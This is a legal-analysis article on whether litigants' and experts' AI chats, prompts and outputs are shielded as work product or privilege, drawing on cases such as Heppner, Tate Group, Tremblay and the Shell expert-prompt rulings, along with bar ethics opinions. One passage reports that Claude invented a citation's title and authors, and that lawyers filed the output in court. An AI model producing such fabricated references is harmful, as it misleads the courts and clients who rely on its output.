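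The outcomes in *Warner* and *Morgan* are compatible with *Heppner*. Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds: it was a criminal case outside the civil rule, and Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers. A pro se litigant is both party and advocate, so the two can't act separately. The second ground is stronger because it addresses Rakoff's reasoning directly. He wanted to protect an advocate's thinking, and Warner and Morgan were their own advocates. He also cited a 2013 appeals court order that denied protection to documents "not the work product of an individual acting as [plaintiffs'] attorney." A pro se litigant can fairly claim to be such an individual.

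The civil-criminal distinction is less secure, because Rakoff also rejected the reasoning of *Shih*, a civil case.

That leaves a conflict over people who have a lawyer but use AI on their own, like the woman in the contract dispute. Dominguez Braswell found nothing in the rule's text that makes protection depend on a lawyer's involvement. If she is right, the woman's own notes and prompts about the expected lawsuit are work product, but under the test Rakoff applied, they are not. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* draws the same contrast between material prepared at a lawyer's direction and material prepared by or for a party. None of the three judges had a case involving such a civil litigant.

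The judges also disagree about whether a user who types something into an AI tool discloses it to the provider. Rakoff treated sharing information with Claude and Anthropic like sharing it with "any other third party." Patti's remark about tools implies that nobody received Warner's text. Dominguez Braswell accepted that there was technically a disclosure but found it harmless.

For work product, the last two views usually lead to the same result, because disclosure to a third party does not waive protection unless that party is an adversary or likely to inform one. Rakoff did not hold otherwise. American Inns of Court's *AI and Work Product* observes that the lack of direction from counsel may have been enough for him to deny protection, whatever tool Heppner had used.

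The choice matters much more for attorney-client privilege. If a chatbot is only a tool, a client who pastes in her lawyer's email has told nobody and keeps her privilege. If the provider is a recipient, she has told a third party and must argue that she could still expect confidentiality. She can draw little support from *Warner*, because Patti made his remark about work product and, in the same paragraph, cited the rule that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives attorney-client privilege.

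### Testing the "tool" argument

Patti's "administrators somewhere in the background" are the main difficulty for his argument. Even if the software is a tool, OpenAI has staff who can read a user's draft, whereas a word processor on a laptop has no such staff. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a paper on AI companies' reports to the authorities, notes that automated systems typically screen AI conversations first, and that no professional with a duty of confidentiality takes part.

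A judge can decide whether Warner waived protection by asking who received her chats, without deciding what a chatbot is. OpenAI's staff had no stake in her dispute with Gilbarco and no apparent reason to pass the chats on, so their access did not make Gilbarco more likely to get them. If she had been suing OpenAI and had used ChatGPT to prepare, her opponent would have held her strategy, even though the program is not a person.

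The possibility of a subpoena is a weaker objection in civil cases. A subpoena does not override work-product protection, so an opponent should get the chats only if a court has already found them unprotected or the opponent has shown substantial need. It is therefore circular to argue that the chats lose protection because a subpoena might succeed, and the same argument would remove protection from a paper draft kept in a rented storage unit. Recchio's opponents tried to subpoena his chats from OpenAI and failed, but he had to learn of the subpoena and object to it, because OpenAI could not be expected to know which chats were trial preparation.

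The objection has more force in a criminal case because the government is the adversary. *AI on Trial in New York*, a post by Midpage, which sells AI research tools to lawyers, points out that a provider's right to give data to government authorities may then make disclosure to the adversary more likely, and argues that a court should weigh this as a question of waiver. That seems right, and it would make Anthropic's terms more important in a case like Heppner's than they were in Morgan's. But a general right to disclose data does not by itself make it substantially likely that prosecutors will get a particular chat.

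Pro se litigants also need to show that they were preparing for a lawsuit. The Employer Handbook gives the example of an employee who asks ChatGPT to help her complain to human resources about discrimination. She has no attorney-client privilege and can claim work product only if she was already preparing for litigation. Many people in Warner's position will have started using a chatbot well before that point, and an employer could ask for those early chats without seeking trial preparation materials. *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026), from the large litigation firm Lewis Brisbois, recommends such narrower demands, aimed at unprivileged facts and at when a party used AI.

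## Tate Group v. Legacy and Fontainebleau v. Boteach: chats judged one by one

Kris Tate's company had lawyers in its lawsuit over the buyout of a car dealership, but Tate also discussed the case with ChatGPT on his own. Warner and Morgan had no lawyers, so Tate's position is closer than theirs to that of the woman in the contract dispute. In June 2026 a Texas judge read the chats privately and let the company withhold most of them. In October a federal magistrate judge in Florida refused to protect a rabbi's AI chats as a group and left him to justify withholding each one.

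### How the Texas judge read the rule

Tate Group Automotive sued Legacy Automotive Capital and others in the Texas Business Court, a state trial court for commercial disputes. Tate Group withheld its principal's chats with ChatGPT as attorney work product. The defendants argued that a nonlawyer's chats with an AI tool can't be work product, and that Tate Group had in any case waived the protection by giving the material to ChatGPT.

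Judge Grant Dorfman reviewed the chats *in camera*, reading them himself before deciding whether the other side could, and ruled on June 3. *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* (Schwegmann and Barnes, 2026) reports that he found the conversations "plainly appear on their face" to meet the definition in Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 192.5(a)(1). That rule covers "material prepared or mental impressions developed" for trial or in anticipation of litigation, if the work is "by or for a party" or the party's representatives. Tate was preparing his own company's case, so it did not matter that he was not a lawyer. Nor did it matter that no lawyer had told him to use ChatGPT, as ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) points out.

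Dorfman rejected part of the claim and ordered the company to produce a few pages from one document because they were not work product, according to Kelly, Pencook and colleagues (2026) in *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*.

On waiver, he followed *Warner* and *Morgan*, finding that typing the material into ChatGPT neither gave it to an adversary nor made it substantially more likely that one would get it. Judge Rakoff never reached waiver of work product in *Heppner*, so the two judges did not split on that issue, although the law firm Foley says they did. They disagreed about whether a client's own chats are work product.

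Lawyers' accounts also differ on how Dorfman treated *Heppner*. ACEDS says he expressly disagreed with it, while Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) says he found it irrelevant because Texas law governed. If Spencer Fane is right, Dorfman's ruling is less useful to litigants outside Texas.

The ruling carries limited weight. Dorfman issued it in a minute entry, a short record of a discovery dispute the parties had argued by letter, and he let either side file a formal motion for a final ruling. He called the issue novel and noted that every case the parties cited dated from 2026. He did not address attorney-client privilege.

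### The list of documents Tate had shared

Dorfman also ordered the company to identify all "discovery materials or products" that Tate had shared with ChatGPT, including anything the defendants had produced under the protective order. Where it could, the company had to identify them by Bates number, the serial number that lawyers stamp on each page they hand over. Dorfman drew on *Morgan* for this requirement.

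The judge did not decide whether Tate had breached the protective order. According to ACEDS, he was ready to deal with violations "if and when they may be shown to have occurred." He urged the parties to amend the order so that it was "unquestionably clear" whether confidential material could go into an AI tool. Kelly and colleagues think the duty to disclose makes Tate's win much less valuable, since his company may have to admit that he put the other side's confidential documents into an unapproved tool.

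This duty is broader than the one in *Morgan*, where Morgan had to name only the platforms he had used with confidential material. Tate's company had to list every discovery document he had uploaded, confidential or not. Such a list can show which documents Tate thought were important, and a federal appeals court protected a lawyer's selection of documents in *Sporck v. Peil* for much the same reason. ACEDS advises lawyers to use an opponent's list to plan depositions. The duty is easy to defend for confidential documents, because the company that produced them needs to know where they went. Requiring a list of the other documents is harder to justify, unless Tate uploaded so many that the list reveals nothing about his thinking.

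### Is the Texas rule broader than the federal one?

ACEDS attributes the result to the word "party" in the Texas rule. It calls that wording an outlier and warns that the same facts in federal court would look like *Heppner*. But federal Rule 26(b)(3) also protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative," and uses "another" only because it is written from the point of view of the side demanding the documents. Schwegmann and Barnes acknowledge that the two rules are nearly the same and attribute the difference to how courts read them.

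The Texas and federal rules differ in smaller ways. The Texas rule covers mental impressions as well as materials, while the federal rule covers "documents and tangible things." That could matter if an opponent's lawyer asked Tate at a deposition what he had concluded about the case, but a saved chat is a document under either rule. The Texas rule also lists employees among a party's representatives, which the federal rule does not, though it does include agents.

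The federal wording on opinion work product may be better for someone like Tate than the Texas wording. Texas gives its strongest protection to "core work product," which covers only the thinking of attorneys and their representatives. The federal rule protects the mental impressions of a party's attorney "or other representative," and an executive preparing his company's case is arguably a representative of the company.

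Federal courts as a group do not read their rule more narrowly than Dorfman read the Texas one. *Heppner* was a criminal case outside the federal civil rule, and the magistrate judges in *Warner* and *Morgan* read that rule much as Dorfman read the Texas one. In June, ACEDS could fairly say that no federal court had protected the chats of a represented party who used AI without instructions from counsel. But in October, the Florida court said that the federal rule can cover AI-assisted material even if no lawyer directed the work. A civil litigant outside Texas therefore has a good argument for the same protection, although no federal appeals court has ruled on it.

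State courts also disagree with each other. On June 16, 2026, Judge Squires-Lee of the Suffolk County Superior Court in Massachusetts decided *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*. Earl Shealy had received a letter about a possible default on a promissory note. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*, he sent it with the deal documents to his romantic partner, Debbi Fields, so she could have ChatGPT analyze them and draft a reply. The judge ordered Shealy to produce what Fields had generated. *Client AI use can sink work product protection* (Costello and Tierney, 2026) reports that the judge held that, on those facts, neither the queries nor the output were work product.

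*Shealy* is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of "by or for a party," because Fields seems to have been working for Shealy. It also weakens the claim in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) that *Heppner* is "the lone outlier." The paper argues that the gap between client and counsel in *Heppner* does not exist in ordinary civil litigation. But it existed in *Tate Group*, where the executive used ChatGPT without direction from his company's lawyers, and Dorfman still protected most of the chats.

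### The hotel's case against the rabbi

The Florida case began when Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, argued with a guest at the Fontainebleau, a luxury hotel in Miami Beach. CBS News' *Iconic Fontainebleau Miami Beach suing celebrity rabbi after viral video* reports the hotel's allegation that Boteach then asked it for money to "calm the outrage" that would follow if a video of the argument spread on social media. The hotel says it refused, and the video went viral.

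The hotel sued Boteach for defamation, extortion and interference with its business. It accused him of falsely portraying it as antisemitic, inventing statements and using AI to make videos that misrepresented what its staff had done, according to The Jerusalem Post. In September 2025, Judge K. Michael Moore of the federal trial court in southern Florida allowed the defamation suit to go forward, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hotel's Defamation Lawsuit Against Rabbi Shmuley Boteach Over Anti-Semitism Allegations* (2025).

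By October 2026 the parties were in discovery about damages. On October 21 a magistrate judge ruled that the hotel could have some of Boteach's AI chats about the hotel and its staff. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the judge allowed this because the chats could help show whether he meant to harm the company. Punitive damages depend heavily on what the defendant knew and intended, because they punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. Florida law normally caps them but lifts the cap if the defendant specifically intended to harm the plaintiff and did so.

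If Boteach used AI to make the videos, as the hotel alleges, his prompts may be unusually direct evidence of what he wanted viewers to believe.

### Why AI chats got no protection as a class

Boteach wanted the court to treat all his communications with AI platforms as work product. The magistrate judge refused, writing in the order that "use of AI does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection" (quoted by Crowell & Moring). The court had to look at the purpose and circumstances of each communication.

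Boteach could still claim protection for particular documents, but he needed "evidence establishing that the materials were prepared in anticipation of litigation." A litigant would normally provide this with a log of each chat's date and subject and a sworn statement explaining why he wrote each chat. Courts have long asked for the same when a party withholds paper documents.

Judge Patti, by contrast, had protected Warner's AI use as a category. The difference probably comes from what each opponent demanded. Gilbarco asked how Warner had used AI in the lawsuit, so nearly everything it wanted was likely trial preparation. The Fontainebleau wanted chats about the hotel, and Boteach could have written those to plan a post, make a video or prepare his defense. Nobody could tell which without reading the chats or hearing evidence about them.

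Crowell & Moring do not say whether Boteach had a lawyer when he wrote the chats. If he did, the order is the closest federal support so far for a civil litigant who has a lawyer but uses AI on her own; otherwise, it adds less to *Morgan*. Either way, the magistrate judge could have rejected the claim to blanket protection without saying that counsel's direction is unnecessary, so other judges can give that remark less weight. Crowell & Moring also do not report whether Boteach or the hotel objected to the order. Either could have asked Judge Moore to review it, normally within 14 days.

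### Sorting one business owner's chats

Suppose the owner of a small furniture company falls out with a timber supplier, hires a lawyer and ends up in a civil lawsuit. Over several months she has five chats with a consumer chatbot, all on her own initiative. The table shows how a court that followed Dorfman and the Florida magistrate judge on work product would probably treat each chat.

| Chat | Attorney-client privilege | Work product | Do the answers differ? |
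|---|---|---|---|
| Before any dispute, she asks whether a late delivery would let her cancel an order | No | No | No |
| After the supplier's demand letter, she asks how to answer its claims | No | Probably yes | **Yes** |
| She pastes in her lawyer's email about the lawsuit and asks for a summary | The email was privileged, but she may have waived it | Probably yes | **Yes**, if she waived privilege |
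| She drafts a press statement about the dispute | No | Probably no | No |
| She uploads the supplier's documents from discovery and asks for weak points | No | Probably yes for her questions and the analysis, but not for the supplier's documents | **Yes** |

**Before any dispute.** No lawyer took part in the first chat and she was not expecting a lawsuit, so neither protection applied. Texas courts ask whether a reasonable person would have seen a substantial chance of litigation, and whether the party believed in good faith that there was one and did the work to prepare for it. A general worry about late deliveries would not meet that test. The supplier could use the chat to show how she understood the contract before she had a reason to argue about it.

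If the chat came after the demand letter, the letter gives her dated evidence that she expected a lawsuit, which is what the Florida court wanted. She would still need to show that she was preparing for one. If she asked whether it would be cheaper to pay and keep the supplier, she may have been making an ordinary business decision. She would lose under Rakoff's approach because her lawyer did not direct the chat. If her husband had typed the questions for her, the supplier would cite *Shealy*.

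**The lawyer's advice.** Her lawyer's email is the only item in the table that was originally privileged. Under the footnote in *Heppner*, she waived that privilege by giving the advice to the chatbot's provider. Dorfman's reasoning would not restore it, because he ruled only on work product. But the email sets out her lawyer's thinking about a pending lawsuit, so a court could still keep it from the supplier as opinion work product. If the email had been about renewing a lease and no lawsuit was expected, only the privilege could have protected it.

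She wrote the press statement after the demand letter, but the date does not settle whether the chat is protected. A statement meant to reassure customers is public relations work, and she would probably have needed one even if the case had never reached court. Spencer Fane warns that the analysis changes entirely when people use AI output for something other than preparing a case. If she also asked whether a sentence might count as an admission in the lawsuit, that exchange has a better claim to protection, and she could redact it and produce the rest.

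Her questions and the chatbot's analysis are trial preparation, much like Tate's. Uploading the supplier's documents does not make them her work product. Under Dorfman's approach, she would have to list them, and if the supplier had produced them under a protective order, she may have breached it by uploading them.

The supplier could try to overcome work-product protection by showing substantial need, but that would be difficult because it can question her about the facts under oath.

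Real chats rarely separate questions this neatly, and the owner might well have asked all five things in one conversation. Dorfman dealt with mixed material by separating the pages, which is fair but slow, and someone has to pay a lawyer to review the chats first. Spencer Fane recommends keeping litigation chats in a separate account with clear labels. Labels make the owner's explanation of why she wrote a chat easier to believe, though they don't prove it.

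## Tremblay v. OpenAI and Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell: prompts by lawyers and experts

Boteach could protect his chats only by proving that he wrote them to prepare for a lawsuit. A lawyer who tests a chatbot before suing its maker can usually prove that easily. In 2024 a federal judge in California treated such a lawyer's prompts as opinion work product, the most strongly protected category. Lawyers lose part of that protection when they use the results in court. Expert witnesses have much less protection to begin with. In 2026 a federal court in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to disclose its expert's prompts, even though the expert's team had used a private enterprise system.

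### The authors who tested ChatGPT

Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI in the federal trial court for northern California, claiming that it had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their complaint included an exhibit of prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize the books, along with the summaries, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). OpenAI also wanted the authors' other ChatGPT tests, including those that had not helped their case.

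On June 24, 2024, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to hand over all their prompts and outputs from before the lawsuit, along with their documentation of the testing and information about the accounts they had used. Illman thought the settings and failed tests were closer to "bare facts" than to a lawyer's opinions. Facts that a lawyer gathers for a case are still work product, but an opponent can obtain them more easily. He held that the authors had waived work-product protection, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) recounts. The authors replied that OpenAI could run its own tests, but Illman disagreed because OpenAI could not repeat the authors' tests without knowing the exact settings and prompts.

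District Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin reversed him on August 8. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes the judge's finding that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained counsel's opinions about "how to interrogate ChatGPT." The prompts were therefore opinion work product.

That finding also changed the answer on waiver. Under the Ninth Circuit's case law, a party that reveals some factual work product can lose protection for other factual material on the same subject. But the opponent gets opinion work product only if the lawyer's thinking is itself at issue in the case and the opponent has a compelling need for it. Illman had found only that the failed tests seemed likely to help OpenAI understand the successful ones. McGuireWoods summarizes the result as a waiver that covered the prompts supporting the authors'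 claim but not the work product they had left out of the complaint.

The ruling is more convincing for the prompts than for the account settings. A series of prompts, reworded after each failure, can show what a lawyer was trying to prove and where the lawyer expected trouble, while a setting usually shows much less. Morgan could not show that the name of his AI tool revealed his strategy, and the same would be true of many account settings. Outputs fall in between, since a reader can often guess the prompt from them.

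OpenAI also needed the failed tests less than most opponents would, because it owned the model and had the prompts in the exhibit. It could run those prompts repeatedly to see how often they produced a summary. An opponent without access to the same version of the model would have a stronger argument that it needed the original tests.

### What the music publishers had to disclose

The same question came before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Music publishers had tested Claude before suing Anthropic over song lyrics. They said they had already produced every prompt and output they relied on, about 4,659 records. Anthropic asked for the rest of their prompts and outputs, and argued that the publishers' allegation that Claude infringed their copyrights easily and on a massive scale "fails if those successes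 required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts."

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen agreed with *Tremblay* that the undisclosed prompts and settings were work product. By using some results in court, the publishers had made "at least a limited waiver," but she would not extend that waiver to every other test. So far they had cited Claude's outputs only as examples of infringement, and it was too early to know how they would prove that infringement was easy. She denied Anthropic's request but left it free to seek specific facts behind specific contentions later.

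Van Keulen's approach is more useful than the one in *Tremblay* because it does not depend on whether a failed prompt counts as fact or opinion. She looked at what the publishers were using their tests to prove. If they offer one output as an example of copied lyrics, the number of earlier failures has little bearing on whether those lyrics match. The failure rate becomes central if they call a witness to testify that anyone can get lyrics out of Claude, and it would then be unfair to let them disclose only the successes.

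Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, describes a court order on testimony of this kind. The party had to produce prompts that its lawyers had written and given to investigators or client witnesses to use. Prompts its lawyers had written but no testifying witness had used stayed protected.

Both groups of plaintiffs had also typed their tests into their opponent's product. That looks like a disclosure that waives work-product protection, but van Keulen's order doesn't mention it. Anthropic based its waiver argument on the complaint instead. One practical answer is that a company with millions of users doesn't know which of them are opposing lawyers, at least until someone identifies their accounts. Lawyers suing an AI company have to test its product, but they have no comparable reason to ask its chatbot for advice on strategy.

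A client who represents herself, or who uses a chatbot without her lawyer, has less protection than the lawyers in these cases. If the woman in the contract dispute attached one chat to a sworn statement to show how she had understood a clause, the other side would ask for her other chats about that clause. Most of those chats would record her own thinking rather than a lawyer's, so she would struggle to argue that they are opinion work product. Her best argument would be the one van Keulen accepted, that a waiver should go no further than fairness requires. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a) also limits the waiver if she files the chat in a federal case.

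Anthropic had to explain some of its own AI use in the same case. The publishers noticed that a declaration by Anthropic's expert cited an article that did not exist under the title and authors given. Anthropic's lawyers admitted that they had used Claude to format the citation and that Claude had invented those details for a real article. Van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She did not order Anthropic to produce the chat, but the lawyers had to explain it because they had filed its output.

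### Naomi Oreskes and the Shell documents

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell and related companies in 2021 over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. CLF says the companies failed to prepare the site for rising seas and stronger storms. It hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to testify about what Shell knew of these risks and when. Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's models to select documents for her from those Shell had produced in discovery.

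Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" to find documents relevant to a particular question. According to Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), she also said she had read every document the AI selected and that it had written none of her report. Shell wanted the prompts and outputs. On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose the prompts or queries her team had used. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision of its kind.

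A testifying expert asks the court to rely on her conclusions, so the other side may examine how she reached them. Rule 26 protects drafts of her report and most of her communications with the lawyers who hired her, but not her method. Farrish held that choosing a smaller set of documents from Shell's production was part of Oreskes's method.

CLF argued that it had already disclosed everything relevant because her team had used "search terms," not prompts. Minerva26 explains why this distinction fails for a generative model. A keyword search finds documents that contain the words, while a model such as GPT-4o interprets an instruction and assesses which documents satisfy it. Two researchers could both use the term "storm surge" and get different documents if one asked for every mention and the other asked for evidence that managers knew of the danger. Shell could not tell from the term alone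 which the team had requested.

Shell's need for the prompts was not overwhelming. It had its own documents, so it could look for helpful ones that Oreskes had overlooked and question her about them. But the prompts could show why she overlooked them. If the prompts were limited to finding evidence against Shell, that would be directly relevant to how much weight a court should give her account of what the company knew.

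The system's confidentiality made no difference. Dechert notes that the team reached GPT-4o through a private Microsoft Azure server, which CLF says it rented exclusively for this case. Shell had separately complained that uploading its confidential documents to an outside AI service breached the protective order, and the parties resolved that complaint in April after discussing the setup. The private server could resolve an objection about who might see Shell's documents, but not Shell's request to see how an opposing witness had chosen them.

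### The November ruling

CLF asked District Judge Vernon Oliver to overturn the order, and on June 3 he suspended it while he considered the objections, as Clark (2026) reported in *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. Minerva26 thought at the time that CLF's best chance was a procedural argument. Shell had asked for the prompts by email instead of serving formal discovery requests, and courts in Connecticut had refused to enforce informal requests. But CLF had sent signed responses to Shell's requests without making that objection.

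In November, Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections and affirmed the May order. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports the ruling under the case's newer name, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*. Oliver added a second ground for the order. Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to state the basis for her opinions, and he held that this basis includes the AI prompts her team uses to decide which documents she reviews.

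The second ground matters more to other litigants than the first because an expert has to disclose prompts in her report, without being asked, if they are part of the basis for her opinions. The other side has to ask for prompts that are only part of her method. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that leaves out required information may be unable to use it or call the witness, unless the omission was justified or harmless.

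Oliver's second ground could require too much disclosure if other judges apply it to every search an expert makes. Courts do not normally expect historians to list every library catalogue query they used in deciding which papers to read. The case for disclosure is stronger when a model sorts an opponent's entire production, because the expert may never see what the model rejects and cannot fully explain its choices from memory. A judge could limit the ruling to that situation. No other federal court has to follow the ruling, but an expert writing a report now would take a considerable risk by ignoring it.

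### If the lawyer writes the prompt

*When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (The Initial Report, 2026) points out that the May order did not decide how to treat lawyers' prompts, or any question of privilege or work product. CLF's lawyers might therefore have had a better claim to secrecy if they had filtered the documents themselves and given Oreskes the results. Shell could still have learned which documents she considered, but the lawyers' prompts would have resembled those in *Tremblay*, and CLF could have cited *Sporck v. Peil* to protect their selection of documents.

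Under this arrangement, Shell could argue at trial that Oreskes had seen only what CLF's lawyers wanted her to see, and CLF could not easily answer without revealing how the lawyers chose what to show her. An independent selection makes an expert more credible, but only if she can explain it. If the lawyer writes the prompts and the expert runs them, the party may lose both that credibility and the confidentiality of the prompts, since the order Cox describes required disclosure of lawyers' prompts once witnesses had used them.

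Rule 29 lets parties agree to limit expert discovery, but CLF's agreement was too vague to protect prompts. It covered drafts and certain communications, including "notes," and CLF argued that a prompt was a note. Farrish held that an agreement must be "quite clear" before it keeps relevant evidence from the other side. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts’ AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) advises lawyers to name AI prompts and outputs expressly in these agreements. That advice is consistent with both rulings. Even with such an agreement, a judge could still give less weight to an expert who cannot explain her method.

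### When nobody kept the prompts

CLF may have little to hand over. In August 2025 it told Shell that the team had stored no experimental prompts, and in December Kaurov declared that he had not preserved a complete log of prompts and outputs. CLF later maintained that no log existed. Farrish did not find this false, but Kaurov's use of the word "prompts" in his declaration gave Shell a reason to doubt that there were none. CLF therefore had to revise its discovery responses. If a diligent search finds nothing, CLF must say so in a signed response and risk sanctions if that is untrue. Its deadline is December 18, 2026.

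Minerva26 argues that CLF must also ask Microsoft, which may temporarily keep prompts from its Azure service to detect misuse. If Microsoft kept nothing either, Shell could argue that CLF had failed to preserve evidence it knew would matter. Zero retention, which helps a client show that she kept her lawyer's advice confidential, can therefore hurt a party whose expert must explain her work. An expert's team that uses a zero-retention service needs to save its own record of each instruction, the model and settings, and the documents the model returned.

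## ABA Formal Opinion 512: what lawyers owe clients when they use AI

When lawyers write AI prompts for a case, as the plaintiffs' lawyers did in *Tremblay*, they may be putting a client's secrets into another company's system. Bar associations began advising lawyers on this before most AI privilege disputes reached a judge. The ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, issued the most influential advice, Formal Opinion 512, on July 29, 2024. In it, the committee interpreted the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. Breaching that duty can lead to a reprimand, suspension or disbarment, but only a judge can decide whether an opponent may read the information.

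### From email to the cloud

In Formal Opinion 99-413 (1999), the ABA committee concluded that lawyers could safely email clients, even without encryption. Many lawyers had doubted this in the 1990s because messages passed through computers run by third parties. The committee thought email offered as reasonable an expectation of privacy as the post, telephone or fax. A hacker or an internet company's employee might intercept an email, but someone could also tap a telephone, and federal law restricted both. The committee advised lawyers to ask clients how to send highly sensitive information.

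The ABA amended its confidentiality rule in 2012 to require "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized access or disclosure. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2025) reproduces that state's version of the official comments, which list factors for judging whether efforts are reasonable: how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without further safeguards, what those safeguards cost, how hard they are to implement, and how much they would interfere with the lawyer's work. Formal Opinion 477R applied these factors to email in 2017. Lawyers could still send routine messages unencrypted, but some information now needed stronger protection.

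State bars treated cloud storage much the same way. In 2012, Washington's bar told lawyers to compare a storage company's promises with industry practice, check whether it had kept them, and repeat the review as technology changed. By 2024, lawyers could generally entrust a client's files to an outside company without asking the client, as long as they chose the company carefully. Opinion 512 is stricter about AI tools that learn from what users type.

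### When the ABA requires consent

The ABA's Model Rules bind lawyers only through the versions that states adopt, and nearly every state has adopted one. Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information about a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, an exception applies, or the lawyer has implied authority because the work requires it. Implied authority lets a lawyer send documents to a copying service without asking the client first.

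The committee saw a further risk in "self-learning" tools, which may draw on one user's text when answering another. For example, a lawyer might enter the settlement figure her client would accept. A colleague working for another client might later ask a similar question, get an answer that draws on the figure, and put it in a letter. This could happen even if only that firm's lawyers use the tool, and the information could also reach a colleague whom the firm has barred from the case because of a conflict of interest. The committee therefore requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters any information about the case into such a tool.

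To give informed consent, the client needs to know why the lawyer wants to use the tool, how it would help, what kinds of information would go into it, who might see that information later, and how they could use it against her. The committee said that boilerplate in an engagement letter is not enough. A client who signs a general clause about AI when she hires the lawyer learns none of this, and the lawyer may not yet know which tool or documents the case will involve.

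To explain all this properly, a lawyer would have to tell the woman in the contract dispute that her opponent might conceivably see her bottom line. Few clients would agree to that, so in practice the rule pushes lawyers toward tools that don't learn from client data. Lawyers can still use a self-learning tool without consent if they enter nothing about a client, for example when they ask it to list the usual defenses to a contract claim.

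The committee also expects lawyers to read and understand the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or to consult someone who has, so that they know who can see what they type. The Florida Bar adapted a more specific checklist from its earlier advice on cloud storage. Under that checklist, the provider should have an enforceable duty of confidentiality, and the lawyer should find out whether the provider keeps information after the service ends or claims any rights over it. The provider should also notify the lawyer of a breach or of a legal demand for client information. Notice of a demand gives the lawyer a chance to claim privilege before the provider hands anything over.

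### Where the state and city opinions differ

Other bars have used different tests for consent. The table includes the New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6, which deals only with recording and transcribing conversations with clients (summarized in Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*). It also includes the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version.

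| Bar and date | When should the lawyer get consent? | What about secure or enterprise tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, January 2024 | Recommended before using an outside company's tool in a way that discloses confidential information | An in-house tool may reduce the concern |
| ABA, July 2024 | Required before entering client information into a self-learning tool | Consent still required if the tool learns, even within one firm |
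| Washington, 2025 | Depends on the tool and the sensitivity of the information | The lawyer may not need to discuss the tool if its contract protects confidentiality |
| New York City, December 2025 | Required before AI records a conversation with a client | Consent still required |
| California, May 2026 | Required if the tool may present material risks to confidentiality or security | Depends on the tool's actual terms, security and access to files |

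Florida's position is less clear than the table suggests. LawNext's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers Use of Generative AI* (2024) reports that lawyers there need no consent unless using AI would disclose confidential information. Even then, The Florida Bar wrote only that consent is "recommended." It is unclear whether sending a file to an enterprise provider that has promised secrecy counts as disclosure. If it does, Florida encourages consent in many cases where Washington may not expect the lawyer to mention the tool.

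The ABA committee did not expressly exempt enterprise tools that don't learn from client data from the consent requirement, although its reasoning implies that consent is usually unnecessary for them. Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* says the opinion may raise as many questions as it answers, and whether these tools require consent is one of them. Washington's committee answered that question but then gave an example that made its answer less clear. In the example, a hypothetical lawyer named Lola uses a research tool that her firm has bought and tested, and the committee faults her for not getting her client's informed consent. The committee doesn't mention whether the tool's contract protected confidentiality, which should have mattered under its own reasoning.

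California's test is the most useful because it depends on what could happen to the information, and a tool learning from it is only one risk. An enterprise tool may never train on a client's file and still retrieve it from the firm's document system while answering a question about another client. California's committee warned that poorly configured AI agents could disclose information "across different matters." It told lawyers to limit agents' access to email and client files, and not to let agents send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. The 2023 version of the guidance told lawyers to keep confidential information out of tools without adequate protection, but the new version allows a client to accept the risk.

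The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) also covers agents but presents its advice as an application of existing duties. It applies to both solo practitioners and large firms but acknowledges that their resources differ. Because cost is one of the factors in the official comments, a solo practitioner doesn't need the most expensive product, but still can't put a client's secrets into a free tool that offers no confidentiality.

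In February 2026, Oregon's bar allowed law firms, with qualifications, to use AI agents to question prospective clients, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). A conversation with such an agent could well be privileged even if no lawyer takes part. In *Barton v. U.S. District Court* (2005), the Ninth Circuit protected questionnaires that people had filled in on a law firm's website, despite a disclaimer that they were not forming an attorney-client relationship. Someone who answers a firm's intake agent is likewise giving the firm information in the hope of hiring it, whereas Heppner was not communicating with any law firm when he typed into Claude.

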